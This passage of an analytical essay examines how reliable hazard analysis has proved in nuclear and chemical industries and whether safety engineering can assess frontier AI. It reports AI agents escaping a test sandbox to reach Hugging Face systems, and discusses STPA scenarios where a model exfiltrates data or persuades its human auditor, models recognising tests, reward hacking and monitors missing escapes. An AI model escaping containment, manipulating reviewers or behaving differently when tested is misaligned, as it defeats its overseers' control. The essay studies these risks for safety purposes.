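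More importantly, many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. The failure probabilities they predicted were below the range that the crews' results supported, and this underestimation was fairly systematic, according to the study. For the task with the stuck gauges, nearly all the teams predicted a failure rate above 10%, which is a clear warning, but many of these predictions were still too low.

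The NRC traces much of the optimism to a common assumption that a crew with good written procedures will follow them to the right result. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots. Some analysis teams asked only whether the crew would choose the correct procedure at the start and ignored later decisions. Others described the crew's difficulties accurately but did not raise their estimate of the probability that the crew would fail to match.

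The analysis teams were too pessimistic about recovery. Every crew that missed the deadline for starting direct cooling still started it soon enough to protect the reactor core. Most analysts had assumed, as standard methods recommend, that a crew that missed the deadline was more likely to fail again. The crews had received new information after the deadline, and the methods made little allowance for it.

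The study provides its best evidence about the most difficult tasks, because it tested only 14 crews. Seven failures in 14 attempts imply a true failure rate between about 23% and 77%, so a prediction of 1% would clearly be wrong. If all 14 crews succeed, any true failure rate up to about 19% is plausible, so the test cannot distinguish a good prediction of 1 in 1,000 from a bad one of 1 in 10.

Its designers also made the tasks hard on purpose and often set stricter deadlines than those in a PRA. The results do not show that PRAs underestimate human error overall, because emergencies with several misleading instruments are rare. But a plant depends most on its crew in these emergencies, and a false angle-of-attack reading put the pilots of the 737 MAX in a similar position.

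### The American repeat

Some participants had complained that they could not visit the Norwegian simulator and that American analysts were predicting the behaviour of European crews. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed both complaints. Nine teams visited an American plant, interviewed its trainers, watched a crew in training and then predicted how four other crews would perform in its simulator. At least two teams used each of four methods, so the study could separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

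The predictions were somewhat better than in Norway. For most tasks they differed by a factor of 10 to 30, and they usually declined as the tasks became easier. The visits may have helped, but several analysts had taken part in the earlier study or knew its results. The two hardest tasks were again harder than most teams had predicted. This supports the Norwegian result, but with only four crews it would be weak evidence alone.

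Analysts can recognise that an event is rare without being able to estimate how rare it is. All nine teams correctly identified the easiest task, in which a crew had two to three hours to deal with a broken tube, yet their estimates for that task varied the most, by a factor of about 1,000. The ASSURANCE teams likewise agreed that the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely accident, but their estimates of its frequency differed by a factor of 150.

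The comparison within each method also showed that two teams sometimes reached nearly the same probability for different reasons. One team thought the crew would misunderstand the situation, while the other thought the crew would understand it but act incorrectly. Forester and colleagues write that such findings "call into question the general reliability" of the methods. If a crew is likely to misunderstand the situation, the plant should improve its displays or training, but these changes may do little for a crew that understands the situation and operates the controls incorrectly.

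### Do analysts know how uncertain they are?

A poor estimate does less harm if it comes with an honest margin of error. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which each team gave a range for its estimate. These ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best guesses. Most teams had therefore accounted for uncertainty within their own model but not for the possibility that another competent team would build a different one.

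Kirwan's analysts were also poor judges of their own accuracy. Their perceived and actual accuracy overlapped by only 23%, which suggests that an analyst's confidence is a poor guide to whether an estimate is good. The test does not show general overconfidence, because the analysts overestimated and underestimated their accuracy about equally.

No method in the Norwegian study gave consistently high or consistently low probabilities of human error. This undermines the case for choosing a cautious method here so that any mistake will be on the safe side, which is how engineers often deal with uncertainty. Forester, Dang and colleagues note in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods* that ASEP, a simple method with a reputation for caution, gave optimistic results in some cases. Its users could assume that the crew had diagnosed the problem correctly once it was following the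 right procedure, which removed the most likely failure from the calculation.

Feedback may make analysts more accurate. One of the teams in Norway made probability estimates for the broken-tube emergency that mostly did not match the crews' results. After seeing those results, the team adjusted its expectations of the crews, and its estimates for the second emergency were very close. The spread between all the teams' estimates also shrank. This is limited evidence, since the second emergency involved fewer kinds of task and may have suited the methods better, but it fits Downer's explanation of why airliners became safe. Analysts who estimate the probability of accidents that happen once in a million years almost never get such feedback.

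### Which judgments hold up best?

Hazard analysts make four judgments, and the evidence best supports their ability to identify the main hazards of a familiar kind of plant. Seven teams using different methods found the same important events. There is much less evidence that the longer lists of hazards are complete, since a hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in all of them. None of these comparisons had known correct answers to check against, so they measure how much the analysts agreed, not how accurate they were.

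Estimates of severity rank next in accuracy, at least where the harm depends on physics. They can be wrong by a factor of 10 or more, but experiments can expose the error. When a severity estimate depends on how people respond, as the MCAS rating did, it has the same weaknesses as the predictions about operators.

Absolute estimates of likelihood are the least well supported. They usually varied the most between teams, and there are hardly any failures to check them against for the rarest events, where regulators set the strictest limits. Engineers' judgments that one failure is much more likely than another are better supported than their estimates of how often a failure will happen, such as once in ten million years.

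The tests provide the least evidence on whether a set of safeguards is sufficient. The only safeguard they examined closely was a human crew, and analysts trusted the crew too much when the instruments were misleading and too little when the crew had a second chance. None of the tests measured how well analysts recognise common-cause failures such as the flooding at Fukushima Daiichi.

These results also bear on whether methods or organisations are to blame for false reassurance. The analysts in these exercises had no product to sell or schedule to meet, and some worked for regulators. They still disagreed by factors of thousands and underestimated the hardest tasks, so removing commercial pressure would not be enough to make hazard analysis accurate. However, the participants had less time and less access to the plant than a company's own engineers, and nobody reviewed their work before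 the comparison. A careful analysis in practice could therefore be more accurate than these tests suggest.

Tighter rules would make the results more uniform. When the organisers of the European exercises fixed the definitions and inputs, the spread of results usually shrank. But standard assumptions give everyone the same errors without reducing them, and they remove the disagreement that might have alerted a regulator to a problem.

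All of these tests used systems that engineers had operated for decades, such as ammonia stores and nuclear control rooms. The analysts could consult accident histories, failure databases and experienced operators. A team assessing a new technology has little of this, so its estimates are probably no more accurate, but the tests give no way to calculate how much worse they would be.

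## What do safety engineers claim about AI, and does their method support it?

Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is a new technology of this kind. Safety engineers make four kinds of claims about it: that its developers lack basic safety process, that particular hazards exist, that a system can or cannot be shown to be safe, and that catastrophe is likely or unlikely. These claims depend on hazard analysis in very different ways. An auditor can establish that a company skipped a step without knowing any failure rates, but estimating the probability of catastrophe requires a list of the ways it could happen and a frequency for each.

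### Do AI developers lack a safety process?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, has repeatedly accused AI technologists of replacing established safety methods and terms with vague ones. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf (2025) calls this "safety revisionism" and argues that it leads them to accept more risk, particularly in military systems. According to her employer's profile, AI Now Institute's *Heidy Khlaaf*, she has audited the safety of software for drones and nuclear power plants, and led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI.

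She returned to the subject after an incident in July 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their closed environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, the New York Times reported on 3 September her view that AI companies often ignore established safety and security protocols from other industries. On 18 September she told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data.

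Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues more broadly that testing an AI model alone will not reveal the hazards that come from the organisations and institutions around the system. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he drew on Nancy Leveson's work to argue that AI governance should learn from system safety. He later replied to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

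Claims about process depend little on hazard analysis, because the auditor only has to compare what a company does with what a standard requires. Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made part of this comparison in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Mylius found that the safety frameworks of leading developers mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but that none described a systematic method for identifying hazards.

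The charge that developers have no process at all is out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an approach informed by risk-management standards such as ISO 42001. The narrower charge, that developers don't search for hazards systematically, is harder to answer with a policy document, but a developer could rebut it by publishing a hazard analysis.

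The choice of standard is also a problem, because most risk-management standards for AI predate frontier models and were meant for systems that perform one kind of task (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). A company could comply with such a standard and still miss the hazards that matter, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX while largely following the rules.

Khlaaf goes beyond process in the statement about the July incident by saying what would have prevented a particular failure. OpenAI's own repairs give this claim some support. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, tightened network restrictions, reduced standing privileges and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. These are all ordinary security measures. But it is much easier to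 say what would have stopped a breach after someone has described it. OpenAI also draws a different lesson in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a program in a closed environment) alone to contain highly capable models. Khlaaf and OpenAI could both be right if ordinary measures would have stopped this breach but would not stop a more capable model.

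A poor process also does not prove that a product is dangerous. Airliners were already becoming much safer before the FAA published its formal scheme of severity classes. A missing hazard analysis means nobody has given good grounds for confidence, which is a reason to ask for one.

### Which hazards can the method find?

Mylius's paper is the most detailed published example here of an engineering method applied to frontier AI. He used STPA on a hypothetical AI company whose staff use a model of unknown trustworthiness for their own research. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement, which relies on "AI control", meaning safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model tries to get around them. Mylius proceeded in four stages:

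1. He listed six losses that the company would want to avoid and chose one, the theft of its intellectual property. He took 18 hazards from an assumed threat model and concentrated on one of them, the model sending sensitive data outside the company.
2. He mapped who or what controls each process, including developers, monitoring software and a human auditor.
3. He asked when each control action could be unsafe.
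4. He chose four of the resulting unsafe actions and worked out how each could come about.

He found several types of cause. Staff might detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because of pressure to finish research, and the security team might lack the authority to insist on it. A software bug might leave the model with information the company believed it had erased, and nobody would know because nothing verified the erasure. The model might persuade the human auditor to approve suspicious work. Designers might have assumed that the model would use its file access only for the assigned task.

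An analyst needs a system boundary and a list of control actions for this, but doesn't need failure rates or an understanding of what happens inside the model. Mylius could supply the boundary and the list because he studied a single deployment, but nobody could write such a list for "AI" in general.

The exercise is a weak test of the method. The hazards were an input, so it shows STPA finding causes of known hazards but gives little evidence about whether STPA would find unknown ones. Mylius compares his results with only a sketch of a safety case, and he accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. He also did the analysis alone. HAZOP teams at similar chemical plants often listed different hazards, and there is no evidence that STPA would give more consistent results on AI.

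Mylius cites a pilot at Google as evidence of practical value. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, identified defects, and judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the engineers made the judgment about prevention after the incidents had happened. John Thomas, one of the two people who wrote up the pilot, also co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. Mylius recommends a trial at an AI company, recording what it costs and which new hazards it finds.

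The quality of such a trial would depend on who ran it. Mylius thinks that someone already working in system safety could learn enough STPA within a few weeks, and that language models could do part of the analysis. But for projects with serious consequences, *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) recommends certified practitioners, an implementation plan and formal sign-off by the lead STPA engineer.

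Other safety engineers focus on AI in existing safety-critical work. Khlaaf told Nature on 22 September 2026 that she worried most about AI's low reliability and accuracy where lives are at stake. Rob Alexander considers the risks of generative AI particularly acute in safety-critical work, according to the University of York's *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026). Hazard analysis suits these claims well because the system's use is specific. For example, if a hospital uses a model to read scans, an analyst can state the model's function, count its mistakes against known answers and ask who would catch them.

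*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's approach to the possibility that people could become unable to direct or stop an AI system. The paper argues that the approach works equally well for losses unrelated to safety. The approach can organise a search for causes, but identifying a plausible route to a loss does not show how often that loss will occur.

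The July incident suggests that identifying a hazard can be easier than containing it. The threat model in Mylius's 2025 paper already included an AI model that opens unauthorised communication channels, but in 2026 the assumption that a closed test environment would stay closed proved wrong.

### Can anyone show that a frontier model is safe?

A safety case names hazards and argues that the safeguards against them are good enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use one to explain why a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York described the debate as still "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They draw on the experience of safety-critical industries.

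OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that making one as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

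The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines. They cover three kinds of safeguard:

- Alignment, which means training the model to act as its developers intend. Among other things, a developer should avoid rewarding "reward hacking", in which a model gets its reward by completing a task in an unintended way.
- Containment, including repeated attempts by the developer to break out of its own test environments.
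- Monitoring that can alert a member of staff and automatically pause a run.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* says several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. The veto would give someone the authority that the security team lacked in one of Mylius's scenarios. But these reviewers all work for the developer, and Khlaaf told the Intercept in September that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The Nimrod's safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser.

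OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. In December its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring all companies in the industry to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

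Such a proof needs most of what hazard analysts have in older fields:

| What the analyst needs | Airliner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated function and boundary | Defined functions and limits of flight | Open-ended for the model, definable for a single deployment |
| Known failure modes | Decades of tests and accidents involving similar parts | Some, such as reward hacking, with new ones as models change |
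| Failure data | Good for common parts, poor for crews and software | Plentiful for everyday mistakes, very thin for severe harm |
| Stable design | A type stays in service for decades | Developers keep training and replacing models |
| Feedback from accidents | Official investigations that lead to design changes | Few serious incidents so far |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new evaluations, and then restored limited access. Engineers in other fields also learn this way, but the missed failures mean that the original evaluations could not have supported a claim that the list of hazards was complete.

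More testing would help to a degree. A developer can repeat a computer test far more cheaply than an airline can repeat a flight. By the rule of three, 3 million runs without a breakout would support a claim that the model breaks out in fewer than one run in a million. The result holds only for the tested model under the test conditions, so the developer would have to start the count again after training the model further.

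The model must also behave in tests as it does in use. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of its tests and never breaks out when it does. Only 300,000 of the 3 million runs then reveal anything about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper bound rises to

3 ÷ 300,000 = 10⁻⁵,

or one breakout in 100,000 runs. If the model recognises every test, clean results say nothing about how it behaves the rest of the time.

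Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical computer systems, consider testing insufficient on its own (*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, 2024). The rest of the argument for safety has to come from an understanding of the system or from safeguards that work whatever the model does. Mylius cites a prediction by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, because adequate security is difficult to achieve and it is hard to rule out that a model is concealing its aims.

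### Catastrophe, likely or unlikely

Khlaaf is one of the clearest sceptics among safety engineers who have spoken publicly about human extinction. She called warnings of it "fear-mongering" in the same Nature article. On 17 September 2026 she told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them."

On the other side, *Engineering a Safer World*, a talk at the Technical AI Safety Conference 2026 that took its title from Leveson's book, lists human extinction alongside disasters such as explosions and crashes, and argues that failures in the surrounding systems precede all of them. It treats loss of control as an unfolding process rather than a single moment. The speaker claims no special skill in deciding which systems to examine, and describes how a catastrophe might develop without estimating its likelihood.

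Other public figures do give numbers. Fortune (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said only that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess, an answer she attributed to "the engineer in me". Neither is a safety engineer in the sense used here, but Ibrahim's answer is close to what hazard analysis can support.

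Calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe would require something like the probabilistic risk assessment used for nuclear reactors. But the list of events that could start such a catastrophe is disputed, the safeguards change every few months, and there is no record of sufficiently severe failures from which to estimate frequencies. The method therefore supports neither a high estimate nor a very low one.

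Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability is reasonable for anyone who states a number, but aviation doesn't fully satisfy it either, since nobody can test a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers accept such figures because they can check many of the inputs, such as the failure rate of a valve. Someone who warns of catastrophe could similarly break the warning into steps and test each one. For example, an experiment can test whether models try to evade monitoring.

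Her argument does not show that catastrophe is unlikely. In aviation, the manufacturer bears the burden of proving that a failure will not destroy the aircraft. TEPCO reversed this burden when it set aside its 2008 trial calculation. Yet an analyst can't treat every imaginable disaster as a design requirement, or nobody could build anything. Engineers normally give a reason for excluding a hazard, such as a physical limit, but people disagree about which reasons are good enough for AI.

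Safety engineers disagree about this. John McDermid of the University of York, who has spent much of his career on software safety, is listed as a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). His role shows that some safety engineers take part in the work that others in the profession criticise, though advising on a scientific review does not commit him to any probability.

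### When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

An experienced engineer may sense a danger without being able to calculate it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when to trust that kind of judgment in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, and Klein had studied experts, such as firefighters, who make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and that the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not good evidence that either condition holds.

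An auditor who reviews safety arguments for a living comes closest to meeting the conditions. Arguments go wrong in recurring ways, such as treating two safeguards as independent without saying why, and colleagues or regulators can point out a missed flaw within weeks. Khlaaf's experience with nuclear software is relevant when she says a developer's argument has a flaw. It gives her less practice at predicting whether the flaw will lead to an accident, because accidents are rare in the industries where she learned the work.

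Judgments about how today's models fail are improving for a similar reason. A developer who watches thousands of runs gets feedback every day. But each new model may change the cues, and people outside the developer's company see much less of the evidence.

Neither condition holds for catastrophe. Nobody has watched a series of civilisations develop advanced AI and learned which ones met with disaster. This applies equally to engineers who feel sure the danger is exaggerated and to those who feel sure disaster is coming. Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals can be skilled at some parts of a job and not others, and may not notice where their skill ends. Kirwan's test of human reliability analysts, who judged their own accuracy poorly, is consistent with this.

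### Errors that could recur

Boeing relied on pilots to contain a failure of MCAS, and AI developers similarly rely on people to review alerts and stop a model in time. Mylius found that one arrangement assumed its human auditor would resist persuasion, and he considered that assumption invalid. OpenAI's monitoring rules from August are better than Boeing's assumption in one respect, because they favour safety when people are unsure. Help Net Security reports that a team should pause the activity if it cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so a breach could continue for an hour after the system first detects a possible problem, even if everyone meets the targets.

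The number of alerts also matters. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 runs a day, one of which is dangerous, and the monitor catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. Staff would receive about 1,000 false alerts for each real one. Therac-25 operators learned to press "P" to proceed after seeing far fewer alerts than that. OpenAI sends its alerts to automated investigators before people see them. This makes the workload manageable, but the human reviewers depend on another AI system to select what they see.

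Such dependence can become a common cause of failure, as the flood was at Fukushima Daiichi. In AI, the shared weakness could be the model. In the arrangement that Mylius analysed, one monitor is a second copy of the model it watches, so a flaw in one is probably also in the other. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to test its containment, and expects that models will soon do most of its security work.

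A rise in capability can also weaken different safeguards together. Take a sandbox that fails once in 1,000 attempts and a monitor that misses one breakout in 100. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

But a model skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be skilled enough to avoid detection. If the monitor misses half of the models that escape, the chance of an undetected escape is 10⁻³ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 50 times higher. These figures are invented, and measuring the real ones would require many successful escapes. OpenAI describes its layers of protection as a way to depend less on any single one. This reasoning is sound only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons.

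AI development most closely resembles the accidents when a system's capability outgrows its risk assessment. Boeing increased MCAS's authority fourfold without changing its hazard rating. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing a new version of its safety framework in August 2026 after conceding that the old one was out of date. OpenAI extended its strictest monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools only after determining on 7 August that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Until that summer, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work, but the July breach began in an evaluation. As with the "major" rating for MCAS, an early judgment about where the danger lay had influenced how closely people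 checked for it.

AI developers face a harder version of this problem than Boeing did. Boeing's engineers chose the 2.5-degree figure before the MAX entered service, whereas a developer has to discover much of what a model can do after training it. OpenAI's December proposal would set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values would be hard to compare across laboratories and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a threshold.

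AI models also have short operating records, as the 737 MAX did before its first crash. Frontier models can accumulate heavy use quickly, but developers replace them before anyone has seen how they behave over many years, and an older model's record may not apply to its successor.

### Do the existing methods carry over?

Several specialists think safety-engineering methods apply to AI. Khlaaf writes that foundation models, which developers adapt to many different uses, are "no exception" to the assurance that safety-critical and defence systems require. The Software Engineering Institute (2026), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, teaches STPA to build stronger assurance for systems that include AI. Leveson is more selective about which methods to keep. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024), she argued that traditional analysis doesn't provide enough information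 to prevent losses involving software and autonomy. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she adds that most of the profession's tools are 50 to 70 years old, and that HAZOP, fault trees and standard PRA rest on incomplete assumptions about why accidents happen.

AI differs from the older systems. Unlike a valve, a model may behave differently because an inspector is present. This makes the problem more like security, where the analyst expects an opponent to look for the weakest point and cannot treat its failure as random. The harm from AI may also be harder to confine to one place. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece that recommends nuclear oversight as a template, concedes that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms and that nuclear facilities are harder to hide than model weights (the stored numbers that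 make up a trained model).

Some differences favour AI. A developer can pause a model, return to an earlier version and repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. OpenAI recommends keeping tamper-proof transcripts of what its agents do. AECL had no such record when it investigated what the Therac-25 had done to a patient in Hamilton, and for months it suspected that a switch was at fault.

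Khlaaf and Leveson agree that AI should be subject to the discipline of safety engineering, but they would apply it differently. Khlaaf wants AI in critical systems to meet the risk thresholds that grew out of early nuclear risk analysis. Leveson distrusts the probabilities that engineers use to show they have met such thresholds. For a frontier model in a weapon or a reactor control room, both positions lead to the same practical answer. If the threshold is one catastrophic failure in many millions of hours, nobody can currently produce evidence that a general-purpose model meets it, so the rules of those industries would bar the operator from relying on the model, even without an estimate of how dangerous it is.

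## How much weight do safety engineers' judgments about AI deserve?

A rule that bars a model from a reactor control room until somebody proves it safe works whether or not anyone trusts engineers' opinions about AI. Most decisions about AI have no such rule, so when an engineer says that a system is dangerous, or that others exaggerate the danger, a legislator or company director has to decide how much to believe the engineer.

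Readers could give safety engineers' judgments about AI little weight, because hazard analysis goes wrong even in the engineers' own fields. They could give them nearly full weight, because the worst failures happened when organisations ignored good practice. Or they could let the weight depend on the kind of claim.

### Three answers

One argument for heavily discounting safety engineers' judgments about AI is their record on other systems. Boeing's analysts had a familiar aircraft, decades of service data and an established method, and they still rated the hazard from MCAS too low. When seven teams analysed the same ammonia plant, their frequency estimates for one accident differed by a factor of 25,000. Methods that produce such errors about aircraft and chemical plants are unlikely to be more accurate about AI. But this argument applies mainly to estimates of likelihood. All seven teams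 found the plant's most important hazards, so engineers' judgments about which hazards exist deserve a smaller discount.

The argument for discounting safety engineers' judgments only a little is that, in all three cases, someone with relevant knowledge pointed out a weakness before the final accident and the organisation carried on regardless. On this view, the accidents are a reason to listen to safety engineers more. The argument also requires their methods to suit AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports that part of the argument, calling safety and reliability engineering "particularly relevant" and describing techniques from these fields as useful for assessing general-purpose AI. But other engineers had made the judgments that the critics disputed, so advice to trust engineers would not have helped Boeing's managers decide which ones to believe.

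Varying the weight given to safety engineers' judgments by the type of claim fits the evidence better, since analysts are good at some judgments and poor at others. This approach is easy to abuse, because people can decide that the claims they like are the well-supported ones. To prevent this, listeners need tests of a claim's reliability whose results don't depend on whether the engineer is warning or reassuring them.

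### When does expertise carry over to another field?

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, offers one such test for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. For Ballantyne, an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and people can have one without the other.

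Many questions need evidence or skills from several fields, and Ballantyne calls these "hybridized". Whether an AI agent could escape from a test environment and do serious harm is a question of this kind, because the answer depends on how models behave, how secure the computers are and whether the safeguards are independent. An expert who knows that they lack part of what the question requires has a reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defence. Ballantyne considers three:

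- The other field has no relevant evidence or skills. This works against astrology, but a safety engineer can't say it about machine learning.
- The expert's own evidence already settles the matter. In that case, the expert has to explain why informed people still disagree.
- The expert's skills transfer to the new field. Ballantyne expects this to be among the most common defences, and it is the most plausible one for safety engineers.

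A skill can transfer to a new task when the same principle applies. In an experiment published in 1941, schoolboys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. Some of them had first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. People can also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. When researchers asked middle-school pupils how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, about three-quarters gave a number.

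Safety engineers' judgments about AI probably deserve more weight on some questions than on others. Their reasoning about how a single cause can disable several safeguards at once should carry over well from pumps to AI monitors. Their estimates of failure rates are more likely to have no basis in evidence about the system, like the generic failure rate AECL assigned to the Therac-25's software.

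Ballantyne says that experts should doubt their skills have transferred if they lack a track record or background knowledge in the new field. They have more reason to think their skills transfer if they know that the two fields share a deep structure. By this standard, the judgment of a nuclear engineer who has also evaluated AI models deserves more weight than that of one who has only read about them.

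Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, so whether a safety engineer who discusses AI is trespassing depends on whether they know enough to answer the question at hand. Some people would say these engineers aren't trespassing because AI safety is continuous with safety engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes this view as an "Engineering Conception" and accepts that many technical fields within AI safety fit it, but finds that it excludes some projects that people normally count as AI safety. Even where the conception fits, it doesn't give an engineer the evidence they lack.

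Engineers who don't know enough about AI can learn the field, work with someone who knows it, or make a narrower claim. They can also make a conditional claim, which Ballantyne treats as part of the expert's own field. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how likely a model is to misbehave can still say that if the monitor is a copy of the model, the developer can't simply multiply the two failure probabilities.

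A general disclaimer is weaker than a conditional claim. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses who give opinions outside their field still trespass, even if they add that they aren't speaking as experts. Jurors may rely on the opinion anyway. A conditional claim avoids this problem because it leaves the uncertain part open.

Applied strictly, Ballantyne's test would entitle almost nobody to a confident view about AI catastrophe, since the question involves machine learning, security, economics and politics. He suspects that people must trespass on fields outside their expertise to answer most important questions, and suggests that perhaps they should never do it alone. The test also applies to AI researchers, who are making a safety engineering judgment when they declare a company's safeguards adequate.

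### Do missed hazards discredit warnings?

Engineers wrongly judged the 737 MAX, Fukushima Daiichi and the Therac-25 to be safe. Someone could therefore argue that these failures discredit engineers who call AI safe but not those who call it dangerous, because an analyst who overlooks hazards will probably still be right about any they do notice.

An invented example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose that a reviewer examines 1,000 systems, of which 100 have a serious flaw. The reviewer flags 70% of the flawed systems and 10% of the sound ones, which makes 70 correct warnings and 90 false alarms. After a warning, the chance that the system is flawed is

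70 ÷ (70 + 90) ≈ 44%.

The reviewer clears the other 840 systems, 30 of which are flawed, so a clearance lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 3.6% (30 ÷ 840). The table compares this reviewer with two who miss more flaws.

| Share of flawed systems flagged | Share of sound systems flagged | Chance of a flaw after a warning | Chance of a flaw after a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 44% | 3.6% |
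| 40% | 10% | 31% | 6.9% |
| 40% | 2% | 69% | 6.4% |

When the reviewer catches only 40% of the flawed systems, both verdicts become less informative. A warning raises the chance of a flaw to 31% instead of 44%, because the reviewer gives fewer correct warnings but the same 90 false alarms. A clearance barely lowers the chance from the original 10%. Missed hazards are therefore a reason to trust warnings less, unless something else changes as well.

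In the last row, the reviewer still misses 60% of the flaws but rarely flags a sound system. After a warning from this reviewer, the chance of a flaw is 69%, which is higher than after a warning from the reviewer who catches 70% of flaws. If a reviewer flagged 40% of flawed systems and 40% of sound ones, the chance of a flaw would stay at 10% whether or not they gave a warning.

The argument about missed hazards therefore holds only for analysts who seldom raise false alarms. If they miss flaws because they speak up only when nearly certain, their warnings deserve great respect. But analysts can also miss flaws because they can't tell a flawed system from a sound one, in which case their warnings are close to noise. We can't tell from a record of accidents which kind of analyst missed the flaws.

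Even a weak warning may be worth acting on. A precaution that would prevent a harm is worth taking, on average, when the harm multiplied by its probability exceeds the precaution's cost. At a probability of 31%, the harm needs to be only a little more than three times the cost. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point by comparing warnings about AI with those of Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers, who urged NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that decision makers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice.

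The Challenger disaster is a good reason to investigate engineers' warnings, but not a reason to believe them. People remember the engineers who warned against the launch because the shuttle was destroyed. If the launch had gone well, few would have heard of Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, and his warning might have been one more false alarm that nobody counted.

### How often are the warnings wrong?

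Nobody seems to have measured how often safety engineers flag systems that are sound. The closest evidence is about other kinds of warnings, and it is mixed.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked for health and environmental risks that governments had regulated unnecessarily. They collected 88 alleged examples, mostly from a few authors who thought regulation had gone too far, and accepted four as false alarms. One was the 1976 swine flu response in the United States, which itself caused some deaths. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings.

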